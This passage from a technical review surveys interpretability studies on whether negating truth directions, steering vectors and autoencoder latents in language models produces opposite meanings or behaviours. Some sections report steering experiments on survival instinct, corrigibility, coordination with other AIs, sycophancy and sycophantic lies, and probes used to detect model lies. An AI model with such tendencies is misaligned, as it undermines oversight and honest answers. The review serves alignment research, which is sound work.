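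The two sides of a latent rarely represented opposites. The researchers took 150 two-sided latents and showed two AI judges unlabeled passages that activated each side. The judges agreed on 135 latents, of which only 2 (1.5%) had clearly opposed sides. One of these separated concrete, countable nouns from abstract plurals.

The judges found the two sides unrelated for 64% of the latents, nearly the same as the 65% for randomly matched sides. The results were similar for the signed latents of the AbsTopK design (59%) and for nearly opposite pairs from a nonnegative autoencoder (63%). The man–woman latent therefore looks like an exception. But the judges could make at least partial sense of both sides in only 36% of cases, so they may have missed some oppositions that were hard to put into words.

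Yet the same latents worked well as two-way controls. Wieciech and colleagues tested a coefficient reversal by setting each latent to strongly positive and strongly negative values and measuring how the probability of every possible next token changed. The two sets of changes had an average correlation of about −0.83, so tokens that became more likely under one setting mostly became less likely under the other.

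When the researchers added and subtracted random directions of the same size, the correlation was between +0.35 and +0.49. A random direction and its negative lie on the same line, but pushing either way disrupted the model similarly. The curvature of the later layers could explain this. If the output has almost no slope along a direction, the term that keeps its sign when the push is reversed dominates.

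Pairs of nearly opposite latents from the nonnegative autoencoder did no better, with correlations between +0.38 and +0.71. Latents can therefore point in nearly opposite directions without having opposite effects, and those that do have opposite effects on the next token may not have meanings that a person would call opposites. The experiments used models of only 1 and 3 billion parameters and did not test flattery, hostility or any other pressure.

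In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B to describe latents' directions that they added to its activations. When they subtracted the directions, the model gave related ideas rather than opposites: "lessons learned" became "lesson plan", and "recent events and time" became "dates and years". But the researchers selected these examples, and they had trained the model only on added directions, so its descriptions of subtracted ones may be unreliable.

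### What single neurons add

Neurons avoid the autoencoder's constraints because they are part of the model itself. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. Each neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. Positive and negative activations therefore move the residual stream in opposite directions along one line, whether or not the model uses both.

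In many current models, including the Llama family, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, a gate and a second value. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains neurons in these terms. The product is close to zero when the gate is closed. When the gate is open, the sign of the second value determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts w.

A neuron may therefore contribute in only one direction, w or −w. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) gives an example from layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron promotes the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it contributes −w. The example gives no evidence that w represents the opposite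 of "John" in the model.

Shone and Dunlap's main finding is that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't rule out that a neuron's positive and negative activations contribute unrelated concepts, because its activation has only one sign at any moment.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues more broadly, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can understand most neurons directly. According to inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the essay claims that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Because this figure counts each pole separately, it doesn't show how a neuron's two poles are related. Each pole would have one main function in a neuron that promotes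 praise when positive and criticism when negative, but also in a neuron that promotes praise when positive and French when negative.

A pressure's displacement also combines the contributions of many neurons. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons had to stay active per token in 23 open models to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The number grew with model size, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. The study didn't examine what the neurons' signs mean, but its results make it unlikely that one neuron's line can represent a whole pressure in a large model.

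The shared part, c, and the signed part, u, may come from how individual neurons respond to flattering and hostile notes. A neuron adds only to c if it makes the same contribution under both notes, and only to u if its contribution reverses. A neuron that responds only to flattery adds equally to c, the average of the two displacements, and to u, which comes from their difference. If different neurons responded to the two notes, and their output vectors were at right angles, the displacements would be perpendicular. A single signed axis would require nearly all the contributions to reverse together. Sorting neurons this way on matched prompts would show which arrangement a model uses and whether the shared part comes from neurons that respond to pressure in general.

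### Curved paths

The best direction may also change from one region of activation space to another. Suppose the neutral prompt sits at the top of a circle and the two notes move the activation equally far around it, one to the left and one to the right. Both notes also move it downward, so their displacements share a component even though there is only one path. If each note moves the activation through an angle θ, the cosine between the displacements is −cos θ. This is close to −1 for small angles, but at 60 degrees it is −0.5, and ablating one displacement removes only 25% of the other's squared length. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) found signs of such curvature by comparing the shortest path between activations within a learned curved space to the straight-line distance. The ratio was often well above 1 and varied between concepts such as power-seeking and willingness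 to accept correction. The method lengthens paths through regions where the data are sparse, so some of the excess may reflect uncertainty instead of curvature. Still, steering along curved paths generally worked better than straight-line steering in two small models, and its advantage grew with the curvature on artificial data. The study did not reverse a pressure, but varying a pressure's strength could help to tell a curved path from a separate shared signal. The cosine approaches −1 on a smooth curve as both pressures weaken, but stays the same if c and u shrink in proportion.

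## What happens to a truth direction when the statement is negated?

The best-studied example of reversal for a learned direction is the negation of true and false statements. Researchers have a model read many true and false statements and train a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations without changing them, to tell them apart. If a linear probe succeeds, they call the direction it uses a truth direction. Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth, so a probe that had learned truth itself would classify "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is not in France" as false.

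Probes trained only on affirmative statements (those without a "not") often fail on negated ones, and some score them backwards. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, fitted a direction to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Its AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, was 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. Guessing would give 0.5, so the direction still separated true from false negated statements well, but with the labels swapped.

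### A general direction and one that flips

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) set out to explain such failures, which Levinstein and Herrmann had reported earlier. They found that true and false statements separate within a plane instead of along a single line in models from the Gemma and Llama families. One direction in the plane, the general truth direction t_G, points from false to true whether or not the statement is negated. The other, the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

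Vicidomini computed both from four versions of each fact: affirmative and true (AT), affirmative and false (AF), negated and true (NT), and negated and false (NF). If these letters stand for average activations, the differences in means for the two polarities are

t_A = AT − AF and t_N = NT − NF,

and the two directions are

t_G ∝ t_A + t_N and t_P ∝ t_A − t_N,

where ∝ means "proportional to". As with the flattering and hostile notes, the sum gives the shared part and the difference gives the signed part.

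To see how a probe can get negated statements backwards, suppose t_G and t_P are perpendicular, and a statement's truth moves its activation by 1 along t_G and by 1.5 along t_P. A direction fitted to affirmative statements combines the two in the same proportions, so it scores each statement as its position along t_G plus 1.5 times its position along t_P.

| Statement | Correct label | Position along t_G | Position along t_P | Score |
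|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | 1 | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| Paris is in Japan | False | −1 | −1.5 | −3.25 |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | 1 | −1.5 | −1.25 |
| Paris is not in France | False | −1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

A probe that labels positive scores "true" gets both affirmative statements right and both negated ones wrong. This happens whenever the movement along t_P is larger than the movement along t_G. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415. If the two differences are equally long, the movement along t_P is about 1.6 times the movement along t_G.

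Fitting the direction to both affirmative and negated statements fixes this failure. In the same model, t_G classified negated statements with an AUROC of 0.954. Bürger and colleagues used this idea in a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) describe it in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, TTPD uses least squares to fit a truth direction to labeled statements of both polarities. It then fits a second direction that detects negation, and classifies each statement by its activation's position along both. According to Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal*, TTPD classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. In realistic scenarios where the model itself produced the lies, it correctly classified 95% of lies and honest answers, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

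A method that ignores which statement in each pair is true can miss t_G even when the data include both polarities. Vicidomini took differences between true and false statements from a mixed set and used a singular value decomposition to find the line along which they were largest, regardless of sign. That line had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. The movement along t_P is larger, as the table shows, so a method that ignores signs selects it. Averaging the true-minus-false differences would cancel t_P and leave t_G.

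The general direction, t_G, may also reverse under changes that researchers have not tested. A commenter on Bürger's summary asked whether t_G might be a mixture of features, some of which would reverse on, for example, French text. Bürger replied that *Truth is Universal* could not rule this out, but that t_G had generalized to new topics, new types of statement and different final punctuation.

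### What the flipping direction may represent

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that a feature like "close association" could produce the flip. Paris and France are closely associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first statement is true. Such a feature would correlate with truth among affirmative statements and with falsehood among negated ones.

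The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it also changed sign under negation, from 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities to −0.63 for negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", the country to which the model gave the highest probability was still France. But truth directions track more than how probable text is. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated.

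Affirmative data alone can't separate truth from association, because the two agree on nearly every example. More examples of the same kind or a better classifier would not help. The training data must include cases where the two disagree.

Those cases don't have to contain the word "not". Marks and Tegmark also used statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and matching ones with "smaller than". In LLaMA-2-13B, the true and false statements in these sets separated in opposite directions, while in the 70B model they separated in the same direction. Probes trained on both sets generalized better to other kinds of statement than probes trained on "larger than" alone, so training on opposites can help even when none of the training statements are negated.

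### Does the flip depend on the layer or the model?

Which of the two directions a probe finds depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 32 layers. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 on. But on negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, which means they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same data worked on both kinds of statement.

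Poulis and colleagues also measured how much truth-related variation lay along each direction. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 t_G accounted for more than t_P, whose share was shrinking. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues argue that the plane Bürger and colleagues found reflects a transitional stage instead of a fixed property of truth in language models. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for affirmative and negated city statements were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, then aligned.

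An engineer who fits an edit to affirmative statements at layer 7 could therefore get a direction that mostly flips when the statement is negated, while the same method at layer 20 might give one that mostly doesn't. Accuracy on new affirmative statements would not reveal the difference.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure to the model instead. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, across six topics and eight Llama models. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and its chat version. They succeeded on four topics in the Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B models, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. Success meant only an AUROC above 0.5, so these counts do not show that the probes classified negated statements well.

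Bao and colleagues tested each model at a single layer, which for Llama-3.1-8B was layer 12. Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P about equal at that layer in the instruction-tuned version. A model that fails at one layer might therefore succeed a few layers later. Vicidomini's result also makes it hard to conclude that weaker models lack a general truth direction. Qwen2.5-1.5B is smaller than any model Bao and colleagues tested, and its affirmative direction flipped, but t_G still worked at the same layer. The simplest reading of the three studies is that t_G can be present even when t_P outweighs it, and that the balance depends on both the layer and the model.

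The truth direction also depends on the prompt. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were nearly perpendicular. An edit fitted on bare statements may therefore miss the direction the model uses when asked to judge them.

### Making false statements look true, and true ones false

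Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they read from its activations, so Marks and Tegmark edited the activations directly. They first swapped activations between prompts about Chicago and Toronto being in Canada, to find which ones affected the model's verdict. One influential group was over the statement's last word and the period. They then added a truth direction θ to these activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones.

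Each prompt gave two labeled examples and then a new statement about the meaning of a Spanish word, which the model had to label TRUE or FALSE. Let D be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over a set of statements, and let D* be the same quantity after the edit. The normalized indirect effect, or NIE, is

NIE(false→true) = (D*_false − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

NIE(true→false) = (D*_true − D_true) / (D_false − D_true)

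An NIE of 0 means the edit did nothing. An NIE of 1 means the model labeled the edited false statements TRUE as confidently as it did real truths, or the reverse. Marks and Tegmark set the length of θ so that, according to the probe, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. These are the results for directions found by difference in means:

| Statements used to find θ | LLaMA-2-13B, false→true | LLaMA-2-13B, true→false | LLaMA-2-70B, false→true | LLaMA-2-70B, true→false |
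|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The edits worked both ways, but making true statements look false worked better than the reverse in 21 of 24 pairs of results. These pairs include directions that Marks and Tegmark found with logistic regression and with an unsupervised method. Excluding the directions from likely text, the average NIE in the 13B model was 0.38 for false→true and 0.52 for true→false. In the 70B model, the averages were 0.62 and 0.98.

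This reverses the coefficient's sign, but the statements change too. The imbalance could come from converting scores to probabilities, so it doesn't necessarily mean that truth lacks a single signed axis. Suppose the model's log odds of answering TRUE are 1 for true statements and −4 for false ones, so it leans toward FALSE overall. An edit that shifts the log odds by exactly 3 in either direction would have an NIE of 0.35 for false→true and 0.86 for true→false. The published averages can't show whether this happened.

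Adding negated cities to the training data improved the difference-in-means edit in both directions and both models. In the 70B model, it also cut the gap between the two directions from 0.31 to 0.14. But adding "smaller than" statements made the edit much weaker in the 13B model, even though it made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and did not explain it. In general, a probe's accuracy did not reliably predict how well its edit worked. When trained only on cities in the 13B model, logistic regression classified the Spanish statements about as well as difference in means, but its NIEs were only 0.13 and 0.19.

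The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against treating a two-way effect as proof of what a direction represents. Its direction was fitted to likely and unlikely text rather than to truth, yet it moved false statements most of the way to TRUE. Truth and log probability had a correlation of 0.95 on these affirmative statements, so an edit to log probability could look like an edit to truth. The correlation was −0.89 on the negated versions, where the same edit might push the model's verdicts the wrong way. Marks and Tegmark ran the interventions only on affirmative statements.

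### How negation differs from a reversed pressure

Fitting a direction only on flattering notes causes the same problem as fitting one only on affirmative statements. With flattering notes, "the mark is too high" and "the grader followed the note" always occur together, so the fitted direction can mix them in any proportion. Hostile notes separate the two because a grader who follows one gives a mark that is too low. Negated statements similarly separate truth from association.

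Negating a statement changes what it claims and therefore the correct answer, so a truth direction has to follow that change. When a hostile note replaces a flattering one, the essay and the mark it deserves stay the same, and a sign-symmetric edit has to restore that mark in both cases. A direction could track negation and still fail to restore the mark. Negation most resembles a content reversal, but the negation experiments didn't pressure the model to give a wrong answer.

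*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) tested whether probes in 16 models stayed consistent when "not" turned a harmful claim into a safe one. Replacing "not" with a meaningless marker worsened the scores in models that had separated the claims consistently, so those models were probably responding to the negation and not just to an extra word. The statements contained no pressure from a user.

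When the falsehood does come from pressure, truth directions can fail in another way. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes carried over well between five basic types of truth and to most tests of honesty. On sycophantic lies, however, the AUROC fell to about 0.55, so the probes became almost uninformative, whereas on negated statements in early layers their verdicts flip. A single probe trained on all the domains together worked well, so the models did have a direction that covered sycophantic lies, but the probes trained on narrower sets had missed it.

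## Does reversing the sign of a steering vector produce the opposite behavior?

Marks and Tegmark changed both the statements and the sign of the truth direction, so they did not isolate the effect of reversing the sign. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced what is now the standard method for steering in both directions on the same prompts in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*.

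Contrastive activation addition (CAA) starts from pairs of prompts that contain the same two-option question but end with different answer letters, one for the behavior of interest and the other for its opposite. The steering vector is the difference in mean activations at the answer letter over hundreds of pairs. CAA adds this vector at every token position after the user's prompt, with a coefficient of 1 or −1.

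The experiment covered seven behaviors in Llama 2 13B Chat, with 50 new questions for each. The table shows the average probability the unsteered model gave to the answer showing the behavior, and how much steering changed that probability.

| Behavior | Unsteered | Change when subtracted | Change when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | −0.02 | +0.17 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.57 | −0.12 | +0.26 |
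| Hallucination (making up facts) | 0.54 | −0.12 | +0.24 |
| Myopia (preferring a smaller reward now) | 0.49 | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | −0.07 | +0.28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | −0.22 | +0.08 |

Reversing the sign of the vector reversed the effect for every behavior except sycophancy, whose score fell whether the vector was added or subtracted. In the 7B model's free-form answers, however, GPT-4's ratings of sycophancy rose with addition and fell with subtraction. Adding and subtracting the vector never changed a behavior's score by the same amount. Five behaviors' scores rose at least twice as far as they fell, while the score for refusal fell almost three times as far as it rose.

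Refusal started at 0.78, so it had much more room to fall than to rise, which could explain its result. This doesn't explain the results for corrigibility, hallucination and myopia, which started within 0.07 of the midpoint and still rose at least twice as far as they fell. The asymmetry remains after converting the averages to log odds, which allows for the limits at 0 and 1. On that scale, hallucination rises by about 1.1 and falls by about 0.5.

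### The same vector under opposite instructions

Panickssery and colleagues repeated the test with system prompts, instructions placed before the conversation. They used one prompt to request the behavior and another to request its opposite. If we treat these prompts as pressures, the experiment includes something close to a behavior reversal.

| Behavior | System prompt | Subtracted | Unsteered | Added |
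|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | None | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Corrigibility | Asks for it | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Corrigibility | Asks for the opposite | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Myopia | None | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Myopia | Asks for it | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Myopia | Asks for the opposite | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

Subtracting the vector almost exactly canceled the effect of the prompts that asked for each behavior. Corrigibility fell from 0.79 to 0.54 and myopia from 0.81 to 0.48, close to their values without a prompt of 0.57 and 0.49. Under the opposite prompt, the same subtraction moved corrigibility from 0.53 to 0.32, much further from 0.57, as expected from a fixed shift that doesn't depend on the prompt. Adding the vector instead brought corrigibility to 0.59, but choosing the right sign requires knowing which prompt is present.

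Under the opposite prompt, subtraction lowered myopia by only 0.02, so it did little harm. It seems to have removed the myopia that a prompt had added without pushing the model far below its default, much as a cap would. A one-sided feature could produce this pattern, because subtraction would have little left to remove once the feature was inactive. This explanation doesn't work for corrigibility, which fell by 0.21 even when the prompt had already asked for its opposite.

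The corrigibility results are also hard to explain by headroom alone. With no prompt, the score started at 0.57 and rose further than it fell. With the opposite prompt, it started at 0.53 and fell further than it rose. The same vector was used from nearly equal starting points, so the prompt must have changed how the model responded to each sign. With 50 questions per behavior, though, some of the difference could be noise.

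Side effects also depended on the sign. The researchers measured general knowledge on 570 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, with each question reduced to two options. The unsteered model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. Adding the vectors for corrigibility, hallucination, myopia, survival instinct or sycophancy raised this slightly, to 0.64 or 0.65, while subtracting them lowered it to between 0.57 and 0.61. The refusal vector had the opposite effect, giving 0.59 when added and 0.64 when subtracted. Gains of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be chance on so few questions. The losses were up to three times as large, and testing only the favorable sign would have missed them.

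### Giving in to a misleading cue

Gupta and colleagues applied coefficient reversal to seven pressures that lead models to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions:

- a user's suggested answer
- an irrelevant argument for a wrong option
- an irrelevant but true fact that points to a wrong option
- worked examples with wrong answers
- worked examples in which the word "squares" marks a particular answer
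- worked examples that reward judging a decision by its outcome
- a faked earlier answer from the model

The experiments used five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different family. The models had to answer with a single letter without reasoning first.

The experiment used only questions that a model answered correctly without the cue. A case was "flipped" if the model switched to the answer the cue favored, and "resisted" if it kept the correct answer. The steering direction is the average activation for flipped cases minus the average for resisted ones. Both groups contain the cue, so the direction represents the difference between giving in to the cue and resisting it, not the shift in activations from adding the cue.

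Such a direction might simply favor a particular answer letter. To test this, the researchers balanced the letters within each group and refit the direction. Its average AUROC for separating flipped from resisted cases changed by at most 0.041 in any model. The direction therefore seems to work for cues that favor different letters, which is a limited form of content reversal.

To correct the errors, they subtracted the direction from the last token's activation at every layer. They tested each direction on a dataset not used to fit it, and chose a strength for each model that kept at least 90% of resisted answers correct.

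| Model | Flipped, as a share of kept cases | Flipped answers corrected | Resisted answers still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 20.1% | 94.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65% | 15.7% | 92.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 14.6% | 97.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 13.2% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 7.4% | 96.4% |

A random direction of the same strength corrected under 5% of flipped answers in every model, so the effect depends on the direction. On the same questions without a cue, accuracy stayed between 94% and 98%. Still, at least four in five flipped answers remained wrong.

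The researchers varied the coefficient from −2 to 2 and measured the change in the probability of the cue's answer. One sign lowered it by up to 42 percentage points, while the other raised it by at most 7. Headroom would explain this gap if the model had already given in to the cue in most of the cases, since the probability would have had little room to rise. If the figures are averages over all the kept cases, headroom is a weaker explanation, because the models resisted the cue in 35% to 76% of them.

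General disruption may also enlarge the fall and limit the rise. An edit that scrambles the model's answer spreads probability over other letters, which lowers the probability of the cue's answer whatever the vector's sign. Some disruption seems likely for Llama and Mistral, because their coefficients ranged up to 20 times the strength that the researchers had chosen for correcting errors. A 42-point fall in the cue's answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy recovered by 42 points.

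Directions fitted to one cue also corrected some errors under other cues. At the strength that corrected the most errors, a cue's own direction corrected 29.2% of errors in Llama, compared with 21.9% for directions fitted to other cues and 0.8% for a random direction. In Qwen, the figures were 18.5%, 13.3% and 4.4%. But the cues don't all seem to share a single direction. In Llama, the directions for a user's suggestion and for a faked earlier answer had a cosine similarity of −0.25, even though both cues anchor the model to a stated answer.

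Gupta and colleagues dropped every case in which the cue pointed to the right option, so all these cues favored a wrong one. The subtraction might therefore make a model ignore good hints as readily as bad ones, as the attention edit in *Many Biases, One Circuit* did. The study also didn't test behavior reversal, because no cue pushed the model to reject, purely out of contrariness, an option it would otherwise have chosen.

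### Toward the model's default and away from it

A model usually has a default, such as answering politely or writing in English, and one sign of a steering vector often pushes toward it. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) amplified and suppressed six personas in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and helpless. An AI judge rated the answers' coherence. Strong steering damaged coherence in both directions, but for all six personas in both models, the collapse began at smaller coefficients and was steeper with amplification than with suppression.

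Common measures of side effects missed much of this. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even where the text had become incoherent. In Qwen, perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, worsened by a similar amount in both steering directions.

Izawa and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the model leaving the range of text it normally produces. But their vectors compare a persona prompt with a neutral one, so subtracting a vector pushes the model toward its default. Amplifying a persona moves the model away from its default and out of its normal range at the same time, so the experiment can't show which of the two causes the asymmetry. Steering only three attention heads instead of the residual stream reduced the damage, so some of the incoherence must come from where they applied the edit, not from the persona alone.

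Language offers a better comparison, because a multilingual model can write normally in several languages and still be more likely to use one of them. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) steered models between English and Chinese and between English and Spanish. An output counted as a success if it scored at least 0.8 for the target language and had a repetition rate below 0.5. The table shows the share of successes across all the layers and strengths tested.

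| Model | Other language | Away from English | Toward English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-2B | Chinese | 0.288 | 0.518 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Chinese | 0.147 | 0.462 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | Chinese | 0.066 | 0.825 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chinese | 0.137 | 0.365 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Chinese | 0.209 | 0.345 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Chinese | 0.111 | 0.464 |
| Qwen 3.5-2B | Spanish | 0.232 | 0.447 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Spanish | 0.202 | 0.359 |

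Steering toward English was easier in all eight settings. Between Chinese and Spanish, neither direction was consistently easier, so the asymmetry seems to come from English rather than from the sign.

Headroom is an unlikely cause of the asymmetry. In Qwen 3.5-2B, the unsteered output contained almost no Chinese in one direction and was 89% Chinese in the other, so steering had similar room to change the output in both. The normal range of activations doesn't fully explain the asymmetry either, since the model readily writes Chinese when given a Chinese prompt.

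An ablation gives more direct evidence that the model has a default language. Srivastav removed the language component from Qwen 3.5-2B's activations, which placed them at the average of the English and Chinese examples. At the final layer, this cut the Chinese share of the output from 89% to 18%, so the model mostly defaulted to English even at the midpoint between the two languages. The same ablation changed little in early and middle layers.

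In the language experiments, Srivastav steered toward Chinese from English prompts and toward English from Chinese prompts, so the prompts changed along with the sign. The Chinese–Spanish comparison makes it less likely that the change in prompts alone caused the asymmetry, but testing both signs on the same prompts would be cleaner.

### Easier to reach or easier to move?

Which sign looks stronger can depend on whether we measure the final probability or the change from baseline. Jemley (2026), in *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics*, trained a control signal to make a small model of about 30 million parameters complete "The movie was" with "good" or "bad". Without the signal, the model gave "good" a probability of 91.4% and "bad" 3.3%. The positive signal raised "good" to 98.0%, and the negative signal raised "bad" to 88.1%.

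Positive sentiment reached a higher final probability, but the negative signal moved its target much further, by almost 85 points compared with less than 7 for the positive one. Jemley had trained the signal to reach both targets, so it could learn to push harder against the default, whereas a fixed steering vector cannot adjust in this way.

The same distinction helps reconcile the other studies. Srivastav counted outputs that reached a target, which favors the direction the model already leans. Panickssery and colleagues measured changes in probability, which favors the direction with more room to change, as with refusal. Neither measure is wrong, but an engineer who wants to restore a neutral answer needs to know how far the edited answer is from neutral, which neither gives directly.

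Of these studies, Srivastav's separates the explanations best because it includes a pair of languages without the suspected default. Panickssery and colleagues' system prompts also help, since they changed the starting point but not the vector. Jemley changed only the signal in a model with one strong default, so that study can't separate headroom from the default. Gupta and colleagues' range of coefficients mixes headroom with disruption.

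One-sided features are the least tested explanation. Wieciech and colleagues found many latents that take only one sign, but tested two-way control on latents that take both. Subtracting a one-sided latent's direction when the latent is already inactive could have no effect, disrupt the model or produce the opposite behavior. Sorting steering vectors by whether ordinary text ever produces their negative would help distinguish these outcomes.

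### Inputs that steer backwards

Average effects can hide inputs on which a vector does the opposite of what the engineer intended. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) called these inputs anti-steerable in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They steered each input with seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to how strongly the model favored the answer showing the behavior. A negative slope means that the model tended to favor that answer less as the coefficient increased. In several of the 40 datasets, almost half the inputs had a negative slope.

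A single slope covers both signs, so it can't show whether a model responds more to one of them. But the slopes did reveal some causes of the backward effects. Models were generally easier to steer when the target answer was "Yes" than when it was "No", and on some datasets the answer's letter mattered too. Both biases appeared even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and words in the data used to fit the vectors. The bias toward "Yes" is a particular problem for edits against undue agreement, because agreeing usually means saying "yes".

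They also fitted vectors under one prompt and applied them under another, including from prompts that encouraged a behavior to prompts that discouraged it. The rank correlation between steerability in the original and new settings was 0.89 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 0.69 in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Vectors transferred less well when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts. Reversing the pressure creates such a difference, so a vector fitted against one pressure may be weaker against the opposite one.

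Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering moved about a third of inputs the wrong way in Llama-2-7B-Chat, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across 36 datasets. Fewer inputs moved the wrong way when the differences between individual pairs of activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations overlapped less along the steering vector. If the differences are scattered, their average describes few of the inputs well.

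Braun and colleagues used seven types of prompt to fit steering vectors for the same behavior, and the cosines between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. No prompt type was clearly better. Two nearly perpendicular vectors can therefore steer a behavior about equally well, and there is no reason to assume they would have the same effect when the pressure reverses.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

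SNR = |μ|² / (V₊ + V₋),

where μ is the difference in means, and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of the activations with and without the behavior. The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. In artificial data with a known true direction, it had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the fitted vector matched that direction. Poor steering may therefore often come from a badly estimated vector, even when the behavior does have a direction. But the evidence from real models is only correlational, and it concerns the average slope instead of the share of inputs that steer backwards.

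*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) seems to contradict this. Across 50 behaviors, the size of the activation difference between positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked. The results may be compatible, because the signal-to-noise ratio also accounts for variation within each group, and a large difference is of little use if that variation is even larger.

Azizi and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how later layers respond. They removed the part of each steering vector along the most sharply curved directions, which typically shortened the vector by less than 3%. The cleaned vector did better than the original in open-ended text in all 25 conditions. On three of their four tasks, the standard vector also had the wrong sign at most layers. This is a more basic problem than a minority of inputs responding backwards, because the average effect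 is backwards too.

### Vectors with the wrong sign

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied this second problem in individual attention heads. They looked for vectors that detect a concept well but suppress it when added. One vector in Qwen 2.5 14B separated wealth-seeking answers from others with an AUROC of 0.97, but the model's wealth-seeking score fell steadily as the coefficient rose. The highest score under subtraction was 0.5 above the lowest score under addition.

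They collected 45 such vectors, three for each of 15 combinations of model and concept. Because they picked the strongest examples, this number doesn't show how common inverted vectors are. Reversing the coefficient of these vectors does reverse their effect. But adding the average of the "agreeing" activations doesn't necessarily increase agreement, so an engineer who subtracts an inverted vector to reduce sycophancy will make the model more sycophantic.

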